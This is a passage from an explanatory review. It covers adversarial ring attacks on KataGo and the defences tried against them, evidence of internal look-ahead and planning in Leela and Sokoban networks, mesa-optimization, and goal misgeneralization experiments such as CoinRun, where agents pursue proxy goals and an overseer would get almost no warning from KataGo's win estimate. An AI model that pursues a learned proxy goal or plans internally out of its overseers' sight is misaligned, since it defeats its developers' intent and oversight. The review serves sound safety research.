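Wang and colleagues stopped this attack completely by barring KataGo from passing too early, then trained a new attacker. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which in Go means occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so an overseer watching that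 estimate would have had almost no warning.

The table gives the results against KataGo with the passing rule removed again.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

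The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only by exploiting this weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

### Why more search helps without removing the blind spot

Against an attacker, KataGo won 2.7% of games with 4,096 visits and 28% with ten million, so about 2,400 times as much search raised its win rate about tenfold. The pattern was similar in work that Wang and colleagues cite, where an attacker beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

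Search does not correct an error that the network makes across a whole type of position. Suppose the network overrates every position containing the doomed ring by 0.8, and adds an independent random error of typical size 0.3. Averaging 100 evaluations reduces the random part to 0.03, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.003. The shared 0.8 remains in full unless the search reaches positions after the capture, where the ring is gone and the network can evaluate the board correctly.

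A larger search is more likely to reach the capture, which would explain why KataGo's losses fell. But while the capture can still be prevented, it may be dozens of moves away, and the policy is unlikely to direct many simulations toward a danger that the network does not detect. By the time the search finds the capture, it is usually too late to save the ring.

### How well the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated network using a small search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against such networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

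Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. In the first of the two, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points on the board directly.

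| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network, yet a better attacker beat it more often at a similar search budget. An attacker's low win rate, such as 17.5%, therefore does not establish that a network is safe, because the attacker may not have trained enough.

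All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. The variations look minor to people and are about equally easy to defend against, but the networks did not transfer what they learned about one ring to the next. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would correct the error.

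Search remained useful after these defences. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had just trained against when it used at least 16 visits per move, but it stayed vulnerable with almost no search. Another attacker beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. For these networks, switching off search would remove much of the protection gained from the extra training.

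A different network design did better on the original attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on human games. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, the attack's probability of success was 23.91% with the combined network, compared with 70.44% with a purely convolutional one. This does not show how the combined network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it, since new attacks beat KataGo even after it had learned to resist old ones.

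Tseng and colleagues still think a complete defence may be possible, since defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They propose faster ways to find attacks and training against a varied population of opponents.

### Incompetent failure and the wrong goal

In all these cases, the system fails because it plays badly. Goal misgeneralization is a different problem, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. For example, a Go program could learn to capture as many stones as possible because that usually went with winning in training. In a new situation, it might then capture stones expertly but lose games.

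KataGo does not seem to lose because it has the wrong goal. Its estimated chance of winning collapses once it detects the capture, as expected if its estimate still tracks who is winning. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. They point out that the sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. More search also made KataGo lose less often, whereas a program with the wrong goal could use extra search to pursue that goal more effectively.

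Mészáros and colleagues also tested the chess transformer on Horde, a variant that changes what one side must do to win. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them, while White still has to checkmate. If the transformer's main problem had been pursuing checkmate where it no longer applied, it should have done worse as Black. Instead, it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, although Black has a slight advantage in Horde. It finished last of six players overall.

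An overseer could not have identified a wrong goal in either game from the win-loss record alone. Doing so also requires finding some other result that the system brings about reliably and with skill.

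## Search that happens inside the network

A chess engine with its search switched off no longer builds a tree of future positions, but its network still performs a long series of calculations to choose a move, and some of them might work out future moves. "No search" may therefore describe only the program around the network. Internal search is computation inside a network that represents and compares future actions, with no search program around it. If this happens, switching off the external search removes the tree that an overseer could have read, while some of the planning continues.

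In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly, the kind of network distillation is meant to produce. They chose to judge planning by behaviour, and expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when given more time. But a network with enough learned patterns might pass some of these tests without representing the future, so later researchers looked at what networks compute.

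Whether a network searches internally depends on what counts as search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Under these definitions, a network could form a plan without searching for it.

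### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela's developers had trained it by distillation to match searches run with an earlier network. The network keeps a list of numbers (activations) for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. The final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

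The study used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because the network solved them and a weaker Leela network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information it stores at the h4 square.

The researchers test this with activation patching. They run the network on the puzzle and on a copy with a small change, such as one piece added or removed. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the network needed the information stored at that square. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple patterns would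 mostly not reveal the difference.

Two thirds of the way through the network, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, and found that it averaged 0.55.

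The researchers then studied how attention heads copy this information between squares. Each head has one weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. One head often carried information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as the knight. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the later landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece would do after landing there.

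Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A probe alone can pick up information the network never uses, but the patching results show that this information affects the output.

These results come from positions chosen to require calculation, and the selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, with information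 about positions up to seven moves ahead. The look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

### Right moves that the final layers override

A network can compute the right move and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens to read the same network's answer after each layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations through the output stage, which turns them into move probabilities. This gives the policy the network would have if its calculation ended at that layer. Played as a chess program, this policy was rated 993 after the sixth layer, 1082 after the eleventh, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 at the output.

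In some puzzles, the network ranked the right move first after an earlier layer but not at its output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such positions, which they call forgotten puzzles. They kept only positions where the network could follow the winning line once the right first move had been played, meaning it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

Because the fifteen layers rank moves differently, one will sometimes rank the right move first by chance, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The pattern matched that in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Setting the same attention weight to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move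 still ranked first after the last attention step, so the change came in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

The moves the network overrode were mostly aggressive. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues also applied the network's value head to the positions after the right move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the right move higher. Comparing the two values would therefore almost always have corrected the policy, and a disagreement between the policy and the value head might also alert an overseer. But the comparison required two more evaluations, each of a position one move later, so it does not show that the correct value was available while the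 network was choosing.

To explain the override, Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer's policy favours. They took scores for features such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish and calculated

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where c is the score for a feature, s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ is the policy read after layer ℓ. If a layer gives 80% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that lowers it by 30, the result is +2. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

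The researchers then changed this preference directly. They used positions from ordinary play to calculate a direction in the network's activations that affects how much its policy avoids the opponent's threats. Shifting the activations against this direction at the penultimate layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

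This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override. But the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it works partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles. Solving more puzzles also doesn't necessarily mean playing better, as the puzzle-trained network of Miłosz and colleagues showed.

Sandmann and colleagues took the search used in training and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target was not at fault. In 77.5% of cases, the policy at the penultimate layer was closer to that target than the final output was. Positions like these were probably missing from the training games, and the final layer applied a preference that works well in ordinary positions.

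With enough simulations, the full engine found the right moves in forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search than when it took its policy from the penultimate layer. The final layer helped the search in puzzles the network already solved. Without search, nothing corrects the override. The override also limits what an overseer can learn from inspecting a network's look-ahead, because even a calculation the overseer identifies correctly may not determine the move.

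### Several candidate moves at once

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the calculations behind competing moves in a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responds to squares that the player's bishop can reach. To trace a move, they suppressed the active features one by one and recorded how the move's probability and later features changed. They then linked the features that mattered into a "reasoning pathway".

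In the position Lin and colleagues examined most closely, White could give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The pathway for the queen move carried information about the white bishop that supports it and about a black rook's defence. Lin and colleagues traced the lower figure to features concerning the defence of White's pawn on g2, which had too much influence and favoured a more cautious move. This agrees with the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found, although it comes from a single position.

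Lin and colleagues also found that the pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. The network therefore works on several moves at once, but this does not show that it compares their predicted outcomes. Its output stage calculates a separate score for each move from the two squares involved, which itself encourages parallel pathways.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from much smaller networks that play Sokoban. Guez and colleagues trained an agent with three recurrent layers, which keep their activations from one step to the next and run three times before each action. The agent learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, without a planner or an explicit model of the game. It solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large non-recurrent network.

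Giving trained agents more time to compute also improved their performance. Guez and colleagues made agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such an agent. They trained a probe to predict, for every square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. The predictions became more accurate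 while the agent stood still, so the extra computation was improving the plan.

To check that these plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They then altered the agent's activations to erase the short route from the plan and mark the start of the long one. Making these changes in the last layer led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

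In concurrent work, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the plans on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the direction stored for a box changed its movement in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when the researchers counted success with any of the three alternative directions. The first figure is lower partly because the agent avoids pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck.

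The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to idle for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The agent's plan also improved faster during circles than at other times. The agent had apparently learned to wait until its plan was ready before making pushes that it could not undo.

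Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in their sense. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the agent did not need more thinking time on levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found more of the mechanism. It examined the network's 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and found that 59 of them store paths. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

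The network builds its paths in three ways:

- Extension. Small sets of weights copy a high number from one square to the next in the direction of movement. These weights encode where each move leads, so they form part of a transition model, although nobody gave the agent one.
- Pruning. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase a route that leads nowhere.
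- Selection. When two routes for a box compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. After the researchers removed the weights responsible, both routes stayed active.

The numbers in the path channels resemble action values because they spread back from targets and obstacles and determine which move the agent makes. But true action values would fall as a path gets longer when every step carries a penalty, and these numbers do not. The agent usually prefers a shorter route because that route connects a box to its target sooner and suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

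This is a partial search by the 2024 paper's definition. The network keeps competing plans and selects between them, which the earlier work had not found. But it selects by signal strength and timing, and does not calculate an outcome for each plan.

### The mesa-optimization question

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced "mesa-optimization", the usual name for the safety concern about internal search. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Its objective, called the mesa-objective, comes out of training and may differ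 from the one the developers trained it on.

The argument that training favours such networks starts from variety. The more kinds of situation there are, the more thinly training has to spread its effort. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a simple model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy, and training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. Producing a network that can perform an amount x of its own optimization costs f(x), and training divides the rest among the N situations. The best choice is

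x\* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x].

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With two situations, the best x is 1, which raises the total applied to each situation only from 500 to 500.5. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, and the total rises from 50 to 55. With 100 situations, training should put everything into internal search, which raises the total from 10 to about 32. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Real situations have a lot in common, so a heuristic learned in one often works in others.

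The other main argument is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and for a long, complicated maze, a general method for finding a path takes less space to describe than a list of turns. A network with limited capacity may therefore do better by learning how to search than by storing the results.

However, training might never produce internal search, because it improves a network by small steps and a search procedure may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place. Pressure to answer quickly also favours heuristics worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks of their time to consist of such heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Amortized planning deliberately divides computation this way, so by this argument it makes internal search less likely.

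The Sokoban agent suggests how training can get past the first obstacle. The agent plans by repeating one local step, which extends a path by one square. Even a short extension probably helps, so training could have built the full planner gradually. Other search algorithms may not break down into parts that are useful on their own.

Hubinger and colleagues also pointed out that the best programs for chess, Go and shogi used tree search hard-coded by their designers, with learned heuristics. They wrote that an ordinary network trained by Q-learning would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally to play chess well. They suggested that hard-coding the optimization and learning only the objective might ease the problem. If supplying a search does reduce the need for an internal one, training a network to perform well without the supplied search would bring that need back.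 Leela's policy network only partly fits the prediction about chess. It plays well and looks ahead, but it is a distilled network, not a Q-learning agent, and nobody has shown that it runs anything like a full tree search.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the Sokoban agent that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They cite its internal planning and a learned value function that differs, harmlessly, from the training reward. Whether the agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on whether the numbers in its path channels count as an explicit objective. This is uncertain because the numbers mark promising moves but leave out the penalty for each step. Bush and colleagues claim only that the agent plans, which is well established. Whether a network like Leela's is a mesa-optimizer remains an open question.

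### What a fixed number of layers allows

A network without memory or repeated layers can perform only as many calculation steps in sequence as it has layers. Leela has to process the position, examine future moves and choose a move within 15 layers. A 400-simulation search evaluates such a network about 400 times, and each result can guide the next evaluation, so a chain of calculation could in principle run through up to 6,000 layers. A language model that answers without first writing out its reasoning is also limited by its number of layers, unless its design repeats some of them.

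This limit may partly explain why a searchless Leela network misses many of the longer mates, since a mate in five spans nine moves counting both sides. The limit restricts the length of a calculation more than its breadth, because one layer can process many squares and several lines at once. A layer can also detect a familiar pattern several moves long in one step, so the number of layers does not directly determine how many moves ahead the network can calculate.

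*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found no simple link between lookahead length and layer depth in Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted importance toward attention heads in deeper layers. For moves that attack the king and queen together, the average shift was 0.5 to 0.9 layers, depending on the piece. But the shift was no larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one.

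Memory relaxes the limit, and Hubinger and colleagues expected it to favour internal search because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish. The Sokoban agent runs nine layers of calculation before each action and continues from where it stopped, so it can run 270 successive layers over a 30-step level. Guez and colleagues note that networks without memory cannot carry a plan over and have to start again at every step.

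Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the agent to larger boards and gave it simple but long zigzag levels. It solved them up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onward, no matter how much computing time it had. In the later paper, they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40×40 level. The original weights had apparently been too weak to keep such a long path stable.

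## Where the goal sits in a planner and in a learned value estimate

The Sokoban agent's network may or may not contain an explicit objective. In a conventional planner, the objective is easy to find because a programmer wrote it as a separate part, either the reward function R or the rules of the game. If the programmer changed the rules of chess so that delivering checkmate loses the game, the same search would look for different moves.

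A learned value function has no such part. Under the best possible policy, action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) · max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Each value therefore depends on the rewards, on how the world responds and on what the agent will do later. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean an immediate reward of 0.81, a reward of 1 two steps later, or an 81% chance of an immediate reward of 1.

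With exact action values and an exact model, anyone could recover the reward by solving the Bellman equation for R(s,a). Learned values make this unreliable, because if Q is off by up to ε, the recovered reward can be off by up to (1+γ)ε. Suppose an agent earns 0.01 per step with γ = 0.99, so that each state is worth about 1. A 5% error in the values can then produce an error of about 0.1 in the recovered reward, ten times the true reward.

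### A maze in which the reward moves

Suppose a simulated mouse starts between two one-way corridors, each three steps long. Cheese with a reward of 1 lies at the end of the left corridor, the right corridor is empty, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A mouse that has learned accurate action values assigns 0.9² = 0.81 to going left and 0 to going right. The first square of the left corridor has a value of 0.9, and the second has a value of 1.

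An experimenter now moves the cheese to the end of the right corridor. A planner with an updated reward function assigns 0.81 to going right and 0 to going left, so it goes right on its first trip. An agent that acts on its stored values still has 0.81 for going left, so it goes left and finds no cheese.

Experience corrects the stored values slowly. Even if Q-learning replaces the old value completely at each update, the first empty trip changes only the value of the second square, from 1 to 0. The second trip reduces the first square to 0, and the third reduces the value of going left at the start. Both corridors then have a value of 0, and the mouse still has to try the right-hand one by chance.

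A value network that takes the cheese's location as input can avoid this problem. If its training included cheese in both corridors, it has learned values for both cases, and the agent switches corridors immediately, without planning. Stored values become inaccurate when the goal changes in a way that training did not cover.

### Outcome devaluation and the successor representation

Psychologists use a similar change to distinguish two kinds of behaviour in animals. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. In the test that follows, pressing the lever delivers no food, so the rat cannot learn the new value of pressing from the results. Rats usually press less after moderate training, but often press as much as before if the training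 was long.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained this pattern in *Uncertainty-Based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*. In their model, one system in the brain searches a tree of outcomes, another uses cached values, and whichever is less uncertain controls each action. Search makes good use of limited experience, but its long chains of calculation introduce errors. Cached values become reliable only with practice, so they take over after long training. The model also accounts for evidence that actions close to the food, such as approaching the food tray, can stay sensitive to devaluation for longer. The tree is short there, so search remains accurate.

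The revaluation test applies the same idea to any agent. It changes what an outcome is worth and checks whether behaviour changes without retraining. Passing the test does not prove that an agent plans, because an agent can also pass with a successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Such an agent learns M(s,s′), the discounted number of visits to state s′ that it can expect after starting in s and following its current policy. It stores rewards separately and calculates

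V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) · R(s′).

If the mouse has explored both corridors, it has learned that going right leads to the right end. When the cheese moves there, the mouse only has to multiply the same predictions by the new rewards. But the predictions summarize many steps through the maze as it was when the mouse explored it. Suppose the cheese stays where it is, and the experimenter instead swaps where the two corridors lead.

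| Change | Planner with updated information | Successor representation | Stored action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves to the right end | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left |
| The corridors swap destinations | Goes right | Goes left | Goes left |

The successor representation also assumes that the agent will keep making its old choices. If the right corridor had a fork and the mouse had always turned into the same branch, M would predict no visits to the other branch, so cheese placed there would add nothing to the value of going right.

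### Planners that depend on learned scores

Most planners keep only part of the goal separate from learned value estimates. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to score finished games and learned value estimates to score every other position.

A planner with an up-to-date reward function can still pursue the old goal if it relies on values learned under the old rules. Suppose the planner in the maze looks two steps ahead and uses the old values to score the squares it reaches. The left corridor gets 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the right corridor gets 0, so the planner goes left. With three steps of lookahead, it reaches both ends of the maze and goes right. In the chess variant where checkmate loses, AlphaZero's search would likewise aim for the wrong positions until it could reach the end of the game. Its policy would also keep directing simulations toward moves that were good under the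 old rules.

A planner may also have to learn its reward function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent that learns a transition model and a reward model separately. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the best sequences. Its goal is located in the reward model, which may be wrong. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcome. Suppose a delivery robot's reward model mistakes a warehouse's glass door for its exit. The better the robot predicts its own movements, the more reliably it will reach the glass door.

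Some planners also generate their own intermediate targets. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents accept targets they cannot reach, and so behave erratically. Adding a learned check on whether a target is feasible significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in a new situation. By their definition, the agent must earn little reward in that situation and appear to optimize a different reward function.

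To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule d with no goal. Each explanation gets a probability that averages over the possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · η(d),

where η is the probability of each possibility before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

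Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid where the only possible goals were individual squares. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that went straight to the square where the goal had been in training. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, so in their main experiments they inferred the goal from the agents' behavior.

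Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they take to mean that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Otherwise, the failure is a lack of capability. Their definition covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal or runs a search internally, so a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is only one way for the problem to arise.

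### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues modified video games that generate a new level for every attempt. In each game, the training levels contained a proxy goal that usually led to the same behaviour as the intended goal.

| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end | The coin is in a random place | The agent runs to the right end and generally ignores the coin |
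| Maze, first version | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | The agent goes to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | The goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | The agent goes to the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | Two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chests |

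In the keys and chests task, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but in the test half of the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

In the second maze, it is less clear that the agent did anything wrong. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent happened to generalize by colour. CoinRun has the same ambiguity, except that people know which goal the designers had in mind.

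Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The maze agent was harder to correct. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the corner of the maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

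These agents were feedforward networks trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free method, and they used no search in training or in the tests. The experiments therefore don't show whether distilling a search makes goal misgeneralization more or less likely. A planner with CoinRun's real rules and reward function would have gone for the coin, but a planner that had to learn its reward function from the same levels would have faced the same ambiguity as the agents, since a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit those levels equally well.

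### An actor and a critic with different proxies

PPO trains a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose its moves.

Langosco and colleagues gave the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, to find out what its value estimates depended on. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This didn't make the critic's predictions less accurate during training, because the reward always came at the end of the level.

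The researchers then replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values to the position just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had also been seeking that position, it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, even though both were trained in the same run on the same rewards.

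The choice between policy and value lookup could therefore change which wrong goal a system pursues. In CoinRun, the network's policy and value estimates favored different outcomes. An agent using one-step value lookup would probably have stopped at the wall, although Langosco and colleagues did not test this. Policies and values can also disagree about which action serves the same goal. Leela's value head, for example, favored the correct move in most of the forgotten puzzles.

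The disagreement also makes the problem harder to fix. Even if the critic had learned the intended goal, the actor might not have, because the actor learns its own shortcut to whatever the critic rewards.

### Other ways for a proxy to come apart

Shah and colleagues found the effect in a case nobody had designed to show it. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an initially unknown order. During training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers supplied a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and incurring penalties, even though its past rewards were part of its input. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and did much less damage.

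A proxy can also diverge from the intended goal just because episodes run longer. In another of their tests, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and shields destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around it, so it learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

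A language model made a similar error without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of asking for the values of an expression's two unknown variables and then evaluating the expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

Because they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues caution that these say little about how common it is.

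### Rare levels and minimax regret

The threshold varies by environment, so the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three small grid mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in two of the mazes until this share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization in the third.

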